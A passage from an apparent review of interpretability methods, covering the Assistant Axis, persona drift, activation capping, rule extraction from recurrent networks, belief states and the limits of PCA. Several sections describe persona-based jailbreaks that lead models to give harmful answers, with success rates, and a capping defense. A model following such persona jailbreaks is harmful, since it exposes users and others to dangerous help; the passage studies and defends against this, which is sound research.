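PC1 and the difference of means can point in different directions. Suppose role vectors have a mean of (0, 0), with a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the Assistant is at (0, 5). PC1 follows the first coordinate, on which the Assistant is average. The difference of means is (0, 5), which points from the average role to the Assistant. Adding the Assistant to a table of 450 roles would hardly change PC1, because one row contributes so little variance.

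In the three main models, PC1 and the difference of means had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. That is very high for a space with thousands of dimensions, but 0.71 is still an angle of about 45 degrees. Steering the models with either direction had similar effects, and both directions detected drift in similar kinds of conversation. PC1 worked less well than the difference of means for limiting harmful responses.

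They recommend this mainly because PC1 can mean different things in different models. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3, PC1 did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default state wasn't at either end. A difference of means always points from the average role to the Assistant, because the researcher chooses the two groups to compare.

This guarantee also makes the difference of means weaker evidence about the structure of persona space. Taking the difference would produce an "Assistant Axis" even if the Assistant were in the middle of every component. The result also includes anything else that differs between the two groups. In Yoo's replication, for example, only the role responses came with a system prompt. PC1 can show that a contrast dominates a table, while a difference of means is better for measuring a contrast chosen in advance. *Do Linear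 Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) sets up the same comparison for detecting deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The subtraction removes whatever the Assistant and the roles have in common. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for these shared parts using sparse autoencoders on Gemma 3 4B. They compared default answers, answers as one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and stories about characters. After filtering, the default answers shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the persona answers at an early, a middle and a late layer, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories.

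In Danilov's account, a role the Assistant plays keeps a core of Assistant features and adds an immersive state and its own content, so the two are not simply opposites.

### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues next used the axis to track models during conversations. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI, with another language model writing the user's messages. At each turn, they averaged the states over the response tokens and over all conversations, then projected the result onto the axis.

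Coding conversations stayed in the Assistant's range. Writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for particular creative voices. All three models moved towards the non-Assistant end in the therapy and philosophy conversations. The pattern held with three different language models playing the user, so one simulated user's habits probably didn't cause it, but real people might behave differently.

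The evidence is weak that this "drift" is a gradual slide that builds on itself. The researchers used the content of each user message to predict where the next response would fall on the axis. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on the latest message. A falling curve could just mean that users asked for more emotional or self-reflective answers as the conversation went on. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the Assistant end, and in one conversation such requests brought Qwen back to it.

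Danilov and colleagues found that when users expressed strong emotions, Gemma entered a theatrical, immersive mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. They suggest that this mode corresponds to movement along the Assistant Axis.

Fifteen turns of coding help are also a mild test, since coding agents now work in much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) is a benchmark for persona drift in such sessions. In one of its tests, the model must reply with a single command and no introduction or formatting, so a simple program can check whether it complied.

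### Position on the axis and harmful answers

To test whether distance from the Assistant predicts harmful answers, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions. They then tried each of 440 harmful requests as the second turn of each conversation. The correlation between the model's distance from the Assistant after the first turn and its rate of harmful answers on the second was between 0.39 and 0.52.

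A correlation of that size accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. States at the Assistant end very rarely led to harm, but states far from it varied widely in how often they did. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance is therefore more useful for detecting a change than for measuring danger. The role prompt also remained in the conversation, so it could have affected both the position on the axis and the later answer. To test whether the position itself matters, the researchers had to change it.

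### Activation capping

Activation capping limits how far a state can move away from the Assistant. If h is the state, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is a threshold, the new state is

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. A state with a projection of 6 stays the same, because min(1, 0) is 0. A state with a projection of 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. The state's components at right angles to v don't change. Steering would add the same amount to both states.

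Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token and at several neighbouring layers, because capping a single layer had too little effect. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Each asked the model to adopt a persona likely to comply and then made a harmful request. Without capping, they succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models. The best settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary.

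With initial success rates in that range, about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks would still work after a 60% reduction. The researchers also chose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds based on results from these prompts and benchmarks, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts.

The threshold was the 25th percentile of projections in a pool of 912,000 responses, including the role-played ones. Lu and colleagues seem to count percentiles from the Assistant end. They call the 1st percentile a stricter cap than the 25th, which is true of a floor only when counting from that end. If so, the cap would raise about three quarters of the pool, whereas a floor at the 25th percentile normally raises one quarter. This reading fits the Assistant's place near the edge, since they also report that the average default response is at about the 25th percentile.

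In either case, the floor is close to the Assistant's average rather than at the lower limit of its normal range. If default responses are spread evenly around their average, nearly half would fall below the floor and get a small push. Anthropic describes capping as intervening only outside the normal range, which is therefore too generous, though the benchmark results suggest that the small pushes do little harm.

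A threshold set at a percentile of a mixed pool also depends on the pool's composition, so adding more theatrical roles would move it even if the Assistant's own responses stayed the same. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a similar cap but sets the floor midway between the tails of two distributions, one for desired behaviour and one for undesired behaviour. This makes the threshold less sensitive to the number of examples of each.

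### The same model in other languages

All of these measurements used English. In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. The cosine between the English axis and the axes from other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743.

Sampling noise explains only a little of this. Two separate runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other in Swahili and 0.969 in English. The standard correction for this noise divides the observed 0.378 by √(0.886 × 0.969), which gives about 0.41. Translation could still play a part, because a language model translated all the prompts and no person checked them. The model also played the role fully in only 38% of responses in languages with little text on the web, compared with 82% in the most common languages.

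The threshold was based on what is typical in English, and it did not transfer to the other 30 languages. The model's average default state was above the threshold only in English. In the other languages, capping would shift the model's ordinary state, so a normal Swahili answer, for example, would be mistaken for drift. The shift would tend to be largest in the languages with the least text online.

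The direction's effect on behaviour was more consistent. Yoo and colleagues steered the model while giving it persona jailbreaks in nine languages. The strongest push towards the Assistant lowered the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%. When they pushed away from the Assistant, using each language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points on average. As with PC1 and the difference of means, clearly different directions had similar effects on behaviour.

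## Tests on networks whose internal variables are known

A network can solve some simple tasks only by keeping track of certain quantities, so researchers can check whether clustering or PCA finds those quantities in its states. They have no such check for the Assistant Axis, because nobody knows in advance how a chat model should represent its personas.

### Extracting rules from clustered states

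The earliest of these tests used recurrent networks, which keep a single hidden state. At each step, the same rule computes a new hidden state from the current one and the next symbol. In the early 1990s, researchers began training such networks to recognise strings that follow a simple grammar, then tried to recover the grammar from the hidden states.

One grammar accepts only strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. To apply it, a program only needs to track whether each count is odd or even, which gives four possible situations. Such a program is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of situations. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) traces many methods for extracting automata from networks to a "clustering hypothesis" that a trained network's hidden states form groups matching the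 automaton's situations. If this is true, each group is a typical state with an exact meaning.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this on seven standard grammars whose automata have between three and six situations:

1. Run test strings through the trained network and record the hidden state after every symbol.
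2. Group the hidden states with k-means.
3. For each cluster and each symbol, count which clusters the network moves to next, and keep only the most frequent move.
4. Merge clusters that turn out to behave identically.

With too few clusters, k-means merges distinct states and the result is wrong. In the even-even grammar, for example, it might combine "odd 0s, even 1s" with "even 0s, odd 1s". Another 0 leads from the first state to "both even" and from the second to "both odd", so the same symbol leads from the merged cluster to two different states. Extra clusters do less harm, because step 4 can merge duplicates.

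Kolen objected in 1994 that the approach might be unsound. In a nonlinear system, two nearly identical states can drift apart exponentially. Two states in one cluster could therefore take different paths on the same input, and the extracted machine would look random although the network is deterministic. Wang and colleagues trained networks from random initial hidden states and found that the choice of initial state made very little difference to the extracted automata. In most cases the automaton classified strings as accurately as the network, and it sometimes did better on long strings.

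This is a good answer for small networks and simple grammars. But step 3 discards the less frequent moves, where the splitting Kolen described would show up, so it would help to know how many it removes. And an automaton that outperforms its network is an idealised version of what the network does.

### Fixed points and attractors

Clusters show where a network's states gather, but not what keeps them there. To explain this, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, looked for fixed points, which are states that the network's update rule leaves unchanged. A fixed point is an attractor if the network returns to it after a small push in any direction, and a saddle if pushes in some directions die out while pushes in others grow.

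Attractors provide a dynamical definition of a typical state as one the network returns to. The earlier definitions count recorded states, so they change with the reference set. The position of an attractor for a given constant input does not depend on the mix of inputs a researcher chooses, although that mix still determines how often the network reaches it.

Sussillo and Barak give an example with two numbers that change at the rates

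dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Both rates are zero at (1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5) and (0, 0). The first two points are attractors and the third is a saddle. With a little noise, the system would spend most of its time near one attractor or the other. The mean of the two attractors is the saddle, which the system will leave after almost any disturbance.

Running a network forward until it settles finds attractors but misses saddles. Sussillo and Barak instead search for states where the network moves as slowly as possible, by minimising

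q(x) = ½ ‖dx/dt‖²

which is zero only at a fixed point. They repeat the search from many states that the network visits while doing its task.

One test searched for fixed points in a network of 1,000 units that had to store three bits. Each of its three outputs had to hold the value +1 or −1 according to the last pulse on the matching input, so the network needed eight memories. Searches from 600 recorded states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions.

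To see what the saddles do, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of a pulse that flips one bit. Stronger pulses brought the network closer to a saddle, until one was strong enough to push it past the saddle and into the next memory. A plot of the first three principal components shows all eight memories, but the pulses lie mostly in other dimensions. PCA therefore found the usual states here but missed part of what moves the network between them.

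Some fixed points are not typical states. Another of their networks produced a wave at any of 51 frequencies. For each frequency, the network's states traced a loop around a fixed point that was unstable in two directions, and they stayed at a distance from it.

### A line attractor for sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to four kinds of recurrent network, which they trained on three collections of reviews to judge whether a review was positive or negative. In their main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, two or three components explained about 90% of the variance in the states from 1,000 test reviews. An untrained network's states on the same reviews spread over many more dimensions.

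The researchers then found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. The curve pointed in the direction that the network's output layer uses to compute its prediction. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. Researchers call a continuous row of fixed points like this a line attractor. The state's position along it is a running tally of positive and negative words.

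PCA plots of smooth sequences can show meaningless curves. This curve has better support because the fixed points depend on the update rule, not on the order of the recorded states.

To measure how long the tally lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the update rule near each fixed point by a matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a small change shrinks by a factor of λ with each word, so it fades over roughly

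τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

words. The slowest direction, which runs along the line, had a τ of about 1,000, and the next two had about 100. An average Yelp review has 175 words. By the end of one, a change from the first word would keep about 84% of its size along the slowest direction and 17% along the next two. In most other directions it would be gone. This explains why so few components hold most of the variance.

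A network like this has no single typical state. Its states start near the middle of a line and spread towards both ends as evidence builds up. K-means would cut the line into segments, but the boundaries would not correspond to anything in the network.

The tally accounts for most of the networks' accuracy. A simple model that ignores word order scored 93.4% on Yelp, and the best recurrent network scored 95.8%. The extra accuracy may come from phrases such as "not bad", which a tally of single words gets wrong. On IMDB film reviews, the simple model beat all four recurrent networks. The matrix approximation was off by about 10% at each step. These errors accumulated over a review, so the approximation classified reviews much worse than the network. One of the twelve networks, a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp, had an unstable oscillation.

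*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines phrases further with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with faster directions in which the effects of the two modifiers faded. The method also extends to more than two classes. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort texts into N classes develop attractors that fill an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three.

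### Belief states

A transformer doesn't carry one hidden state forward with a fixed rule, so it has no attractors of the kind found in recurrent networks. Researchers can still train it on sequences from a process they designed and work out what information an ideal predictor would need at each token.

Suppose a source has two hidden modes, A and B. In mode A it produces a 1 with probability 0.8, and in mode B with probability 0.2. After each symbol it switches modes with probability 0.1. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be certain of the mode, but can keep track of the probability that it is A. This probability is the observer's belief state. If it starts at 0.5 and the first symbol is a 1, Bayes' rule gives

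0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The possible switch then lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Two more symbols give the following values.

| Symbol | Probability of A after the symbol | After the possible switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The last column contains all the information the past gives about the future. Two histories that lead to the same belief state therefore give the same predictions, even if their symbols were very different. The belief state is a point on a line when there are two modes, and a point in a triangle, described by two numbers, when there are three.

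Two such sources running side by side have four combinations of modes, and a joint belief over them takes three numbers. If the sources are independent, two numbers are enough, because the probability of each combination is the product of the two modes' probabilities. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, asked whether a transformer would use the three-number or the two-number representation.

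One test used five hidden processes running at once, each with three states and so a belief state of two numbers. A joint representation would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and a factored one in only 5 × 2 = 10. The transformer received each combination of the five outputs as a single token, one of 432, and nothing in the tokens showed that they had parts.

Before training, about 100 components were needed to explain 95% of the variance in the residual stream. This number fell during training and levelled off at 11. The predicted number was 10 for the factored representation and 135 for the joint one. The main model could not have reached 135 because its states had only 120 numbers. Wider models, with up to 480 numbers per state, are therefore a fairer test, and they gave similar results. Linear regression also recovered all five belief states from the activations.

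To see whether the five processes had separate directions, Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time and ran PCA on the resulting states. The dimensions for the five processes added up to 14, while all the data together had 12, so the five subspaces were nearly at right angles but overlapped slightly. The token embeddings were also factored, with about 12 dimensions, as expected for three processes with three possible outputs each and two with four.

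These results are the best evidence so far that PCA can correctly count a transformer's internal variables, because the count matched a number calculated in advance. This is far more convincing than a low count alone. But in these processes, each belief state corresponds to a unique set of next-token probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the transformer represents a belief about hidden modes or only a forecast of the next token.

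A low number of dimensions also doesn't prove that the data have independent parts. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, which made beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so a factored representation would lose information. At every noise level, the transformer's activations still dropped to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later spread into more dimensions again, and the predictions improved. Someone who analysed that network early in training would have found fewer dimensions than the task needs.

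Small recurrent networks matched the transformers, with 10 components explaining 95% of the variance. In larger ones, the variance spread over more components, though regression still found all five belief states.

### Beliefs in less specialised models

The small transformers had only the five processes to represent, but in a model that also handles ordinary text, belief states have to share the residual stream with everything else the model represents. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tests this case with a hidden variable that has eight values and influences the content of natural-looking text. The belief states were present but noisy. At the best layer, linear regression explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. The regression's most probable value was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer's.

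Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave Qwen3-1.7B long sequences of symbols from hidden processes. They did not train the model further, so it had to learn the pattern from the prompt. At each layer, they ran PCA on the states, kept the first k components and used regression to predict the ideal observer's belief from the scores on those components.

One process had three hidden modes, so its belief state needed only two numbers. With nine components, the regression worked well in the first few layers and again in layers 20 to 26, but not in between. With 243 components, it was almost perfect from layer 1 onwards. The middle layers therefore contained the information, but mostly outside the leading components, because other content took up most of the variance. A plot of PC1 and PC2 from a middle layer would probably not have shown the belief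 state.

Even when a belief state is easy to read, the model may not use it. For processes with four hidden modes, Dai and colleagues replaced internal states in one run with states from another and checked whether the prediction changed to match. It did when they swapped states in Qwen's later layers, but not in the first three layers when the process required long-term tracking, although the belief state was already readable there. In OLMo-2-1B, which did worse on the task, the belief state was readable but swapping states had no effect on the predictions.

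Dai and colleagues also compared several possible algorithms and concluded that Qwen doesn't track beliefs in the ideal way. Its behaviour fits a simpler method that learns to predict from a window of recent symbols. Recent symbols reveal a lot about the hidden mode, so regression can find the ideal belief in a network that never explicitly computes it. This weakens any argument that a network tracks beliefs because they can be read from it, including the argument about the planted variable.

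### Paths through the layers

A transformer can also be studied as a dynamical system by treating its layers as steps in time. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token's residual stream through the 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, recording it twice per block. On a PCA plot, the residual streams for 1,000 text samples followed similar curved paths. The researchers then moved the state to points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components and tracked where it went. When they moved it in the middle layers, it tended to return towards its usual path, behaviour they describe as attractor-like.

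The evidence here is much weaker than for the recurrent networks. There is no known variable to check the path against, and curved paths are common in PCA plots of any ordered states. Each block also applies a different function, so there is no single update rule with fixed points to find. The moves came from one prompt, and each replaced the whole state with a point in the PCA plane, which removed nearly everything specific to the text. According to the abstract, the attractor-like behaviour is in the lower layers, but moves at the first layer had highly variable results and recovery was best in the middle layers.

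Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate against its rate of change from layer to layer, and counted about 11 rotations on average. When they shuffled the layers, the average was about zero. But a quantity rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when the rate is negative, so almost anything that fluctuates will circle clockwise in such a plot. A smooth random sequence would be a better comparison than shuffled layers.

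### An easy feature hides a hard one

In the networks that Shai and colleagues trained, the variables that mattered also had most of the variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built cases where this fails. They trained a small network on lists of 32 binary numbers and gave it two outputs. The easy one copies a single input, A. The hard one reports whether the sum of four other inputs is odd:

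easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The network learned both features perfectly and gave the right answers on new lists. Both outputs are yes-or-no answers computed directly from the last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%, according to figures in a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A plot of the first two components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard one. Anyone who relied on the plot would think the network's computation was much simpler than it is.

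A small calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the two features, e and h, are independent and each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that one unit has activation 3e and another has activation h. Their variances are 9 and 1, so PC1 consists entirely of the easy feature, e, and explains 90% of the variance. The output layer can still recover both features exactly by multiplying the first unit by 1/3 and the second by 1. The variance of an activation doesn't reflect these weights, which also determine its effect on the output.

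When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components, the easy output was still perfect, but the hard one was no better than chance. The hard output didn't improve until they kept at least four. They also pushed the states along the direction for each feature. This flipped the answers for that feature without changing the answers for the other, so the low-variance direction did produce the hard answers. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one.

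t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA at showing the hard feature beside a single easy one. With more easy features in the same network, the hard feature moved to later and later components, and t-SNE maps stopped showing it clearly too. Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way. Two networks that both compute hard features can look less alike than either does to a network that computes only easy ones.

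### Why easy features take up more variance

The easy feature accounts for more variance than the hard one partly because the network learns it first. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and the variance that feature accounts for keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the hard feature is improving. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, and the intermediate steps may not resemble the answer. For instance, a unit might compute the sum W + X + Y + Z, which helps determine whether the sum is odd. But if the inputs are random, the sum averages 2 whether it is odd or even, so a regression on the hard feature would attribute none of that unit's variance to the feature. Lampinen and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the variance explained by all 16 possible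 patterns of the four inputs. With this correction alone, the gap remained large. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases it slightly reversed in favor of the hard feature.

Rare features also explained less variance than common ones. This follows partly from the f(1 − f)D² formula used earlier for giant states. If two features shift the state by the same distance, one present in a tenth of the inputs contributes about a third as much variance as one present in half. Anyone looking for unusual but important behaviour in a table of ordinary inputs may therefore overlook it.

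Transformers showed similar effects. Just before the output, features tended to explain more variance if they were simpler or if the model had to report them earlier in its answer. But the bias doesn't always favour easy features. Image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour is easier to learn. In small networks trained with the Adam optimiser, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) could slightly favour the hard feature. A researcher who doesn't know the features beforehand can't tell which ones the leading components obscure.

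Variance can also be a poor guide to which directions a large language model uses, partly for a different reason. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2's residual stream after block 3, yet keeping only those two ruins its predictions. Massive activations probably explain much of this. A result from Mistral is harder to explain by massive activations alone. The 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions in the middle of the model that best predict its later states. Two unrelated sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%.

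### Computing with encrypted numbers

The easy and hard features could both be read with linear regression, but *Representation biases* argues that a system can also compute with representations that nobody can read. Its example is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it first.

For example, a toy cipher could encrypt a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. Then 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, because 64 = 33 + 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. This is the encrypted form of the correct answer, 2 × 4 = 8, because 512 = 15 × 33 + 17. Yet the encrypted values 8, 31 and 17 don't preserve the order of 2, 4 and 8. Fully homomorphic encryption can handle any calculation made of additions and multiplications, and uses ciphers designed to resist decoding.

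The argument implies that a lack of visible structure in a neural network's states can't prove that a computation is absent. If a network used such a code, its states could look like noise under PCA, clustering and linear regression even though it followed a systematic procedure. The argument correctly shows that this is possible, but it provides no evidence that trained networks do it, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Calculations on encrypted data are very slow, and there is no obvious reason for training to favour a scrambled code over a simple one. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that limits on efficient computation push networks towards simpler formats.

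### What the leading components are still good for

Lampinen and colleagues object to treating a summary of a network's representations as complete, not to studying representations. The easy feature in their network was real, and altering it changed the output, so the PCA plot was correct about what it showed. Variance can also affect what new classifiers learn from the network's states. When the researchers trained classifiers on those states to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if both were highly predictive.

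A researcher can start from behaviour by listing what the network can do, then checking which abilities the known components fail to explain. In the two-feature network, this would quickly show that something is missing, because the first two components can't account for the correct answers on odd and even sums. With a chat model, nobody has a full list of abilities, so the check can reveal gaps but can't rule them out.

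If a researcher already suspects a particular variable, supervised methods are usually a better choice than PCA. Dai and colleagues were able to find the belief states in Qwen's middle layers with regression, given enough components, because they supplied the correct beliefs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites benchmarks in which PCA did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts and at steering. PCA sometimes did better than SAEs at locating where a model handles a given variable, but it generally did worse than simple methods trained on labelled examples.

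## Tests by intervention and on unfamiliar inputs

As the easy and hard features showed, we can't tell from a component's variance whether the network uses it. Researchers test whether it does by removing the component, keeping only the leading components, or shifting the states along one component.

### Removing, keeping and adding components

Let x be a state, m the mean state and v a component of length one. Ablation often means setting the score on v to its average, which is zero after centring:

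x′ = x − [v · (x − m)] v

If the output gets worse, the network relied on something along v for those inputs, though the result doesn't show what v represents. Some of the damage may also come from giving later layers a state unlike any they processed in training. If the output stays the same, v may still matter, because other components can carry the same information and later layers can partly compensate for the loss. Finlayson and colleagues cite several studies that found such compensation in language models.

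If keeping only the top k components preserves the network's output, as in the nuclear-physics networks described earlier, those components are enough for the inputs tested. However, one of them may be enough by itself, and other inputs may need components outside the top k.

Steering adds a multiple of v to the state:

x′ = x + av

If pushing the network's internal state along a direction v changes the output as expected, then v can influence the output. But the network may never use v in normal operation, especially if the push is larger than any natural variation along v.

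A more careful version, called activation patching, replaces the score on v with the score from another input, so the size of the change is realistic. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates that even this can produce the expected effect for the wrong reason. For example, suppose a state contains two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 for sentences about cats and −1 for sentences about dogs, but it has no effect on later layers. The number b is 0 for every sentence, but changing it would change the output. Patching either number alone does nothing. But giving a cat sentence the score of a dog sentence on the direction (1, 1)/√2 moves the state from (1, 0) to (0, −1), which changes b and therefore the output. The direction seems to store the difference between cats and dogs, although the network never uses it for that.

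### Random directions of equal size

Almost any large enough change to a state will alter the output, so an effect means little without a control. The usual control is to ablate a random direction, but this changes the states much less than ablating a leading component does. Ablating component j moves the states by a root-mean-square distance of √λⱼ, while ablating a random direction in d dimensions moves them by about √(Σλ/d). In a table with 4,096 columns where PC1 holds half the variance, ablating PC1 moves the states about 45 times as far as ablating a random direction.

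This weakens one of the comparisons in Delisle and Tan's study of massive activations. PC1 accounted for 99.9% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, so removing it changed the states roughly 60 times as much as removing a random direction. A fairer control would move each state in a random direction by the same distance that removing PC1 moves it.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a control of this kind to study how a small language model handles the second mention of a name. One test replaces the state at the second mention with the state from a prompt that has a different name there. The control instead uses a new random vector for each prompt and layer, with the same length as the original state. This checks whether disruption alone could explain the effect, since an effect that occurs only with the other prompt's state must depend on what that state contains.

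### Components against neurons in AlexNet

Another useful comparison is with single neurons, which are the directions a researcher gets without any analysis. Dey, Taylor and colleagues made this comparison for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (first version 2020, published 2025).

In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 components explained 80% of the variance, while it took the 2,782 highest-variance neurons to explain the same share. The researchers then removed components or neurons one after another, starting with the highest variance, and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In most layers, removing components lowered accuracy faster than removing neurons.

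This is good evidence that the leading components contain information AlexNet needs, but the comparison with neurons is not entirely fair. No set of k directions can hold more variance than the first k components, so removing 42 components removes much more variance than removing 42 neurons. Comparing the effect of removing 42 components with that of removing 2,782 neurons, which hold the same variance, would better test whether components matter more relative to the variance they hold.

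The researchers also asked 22 people to judge rows of images that represented successive points along a component or a neuron. Each person saw one row in the correct order and one in a shuffled order, and picked the row with a coherent transition. In every layer, people did better on average with components than with neurons, and the advantage was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. People only had to see a gradual change and didn't have to name it, so the test can't show that a name for a component would be right.

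AlexNet's neurons are a harder benchmark than random directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that after a random rotation of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 80% fewer distinct visual concepts matched a single direction. The components still did better than the neurons in the user study.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues had already found a weakness of PCA in the 2020 version, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They built an artificial bank of 28 edge filters that differed only in frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, whether they kept three components or six. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions with statistically independent scores, recovered all three. The researchers suggest that PCA failed because its components have to be at right angles.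 The comparison relies on their visual judgment of the images, though they knew in advance which three properties the methods should recover.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

When a researcher keeps only the top k components and the network's output barely changes, the result applies to inputs like those tested. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested what happens on other inputs in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first released in 2023).

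They trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. After training the models on 200,000 strings, the researchers tested them on brackets that closed at least ten positions after opening. Accuracy was perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% on strings with deeper nesting.

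The models had two layers with one attention head each. An attention head computes two short vectors for every position, a query and a key, and gives an earlier position more attention if its key has a larger dot product with the current query. The first layer appeared to work out the nesting depth, and the second used the depth to find the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

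1. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, applied a singular value decomposition (the method most software uses for PCA), and kept only the first few directions.
2. They ran k-means on the keys and on the queries, then replaced each one with its nearest cluster centre.
3. They gave all the attention to the position with the highest score. This doesn't depend on any sample of data.

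With only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect. Simplifying the model by clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who had studied only the four-dimensional version would have underestimated how well the original model generalises.

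The third simplification, by contrast, matched the original model on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the model.

One of the leading directions separated odd depths from even ones, and the errors suggest that the low-dimensional version failed because it kept this coarse distinction but lost finer information about depth. When the original model made a mistake at shallow depths, it often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low, and a version with eight dimensions made the same kind of mistake. The two diverged beyond depth ten, and at depths 11 and 12 the eight-dimensional version failed on cases the original got right.

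A component can be useless on one set of inputs and decisive on another. Suppose a state has two independent numbers, and the output is the sign of the first plus twice the second. On familiar inputs, the first number is 1 or −1 and the second is 0.1 or −0.1. PC1 follows the first number, explains 99% of the variance and gives the right output every time. On unfamiliar inputs, the second number is also 1 or −1, so it always determines the sign. Keeping only PC1 then gives the right output half the time.

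Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained four-layer models on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The match was no worse on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help predict the brackets.

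The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for an unseen language. This head seemed to copy earlier text, which requires matching a name exactly. A few dimensions may be enough for guesses based on nearby characters but not for exact matching.

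Fitting the components on more varied inputs would probably help in some cases. But even when a feature is present, it can have too little variance to reach the leading components, as with the hard feature described earlier.

These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time, so the size of the gap in a large model is uncertain. The English-based threshold that failed in other languages came from a 32-billion-parameter model, but it applied to a single direction and didn't test whether k components are enough.

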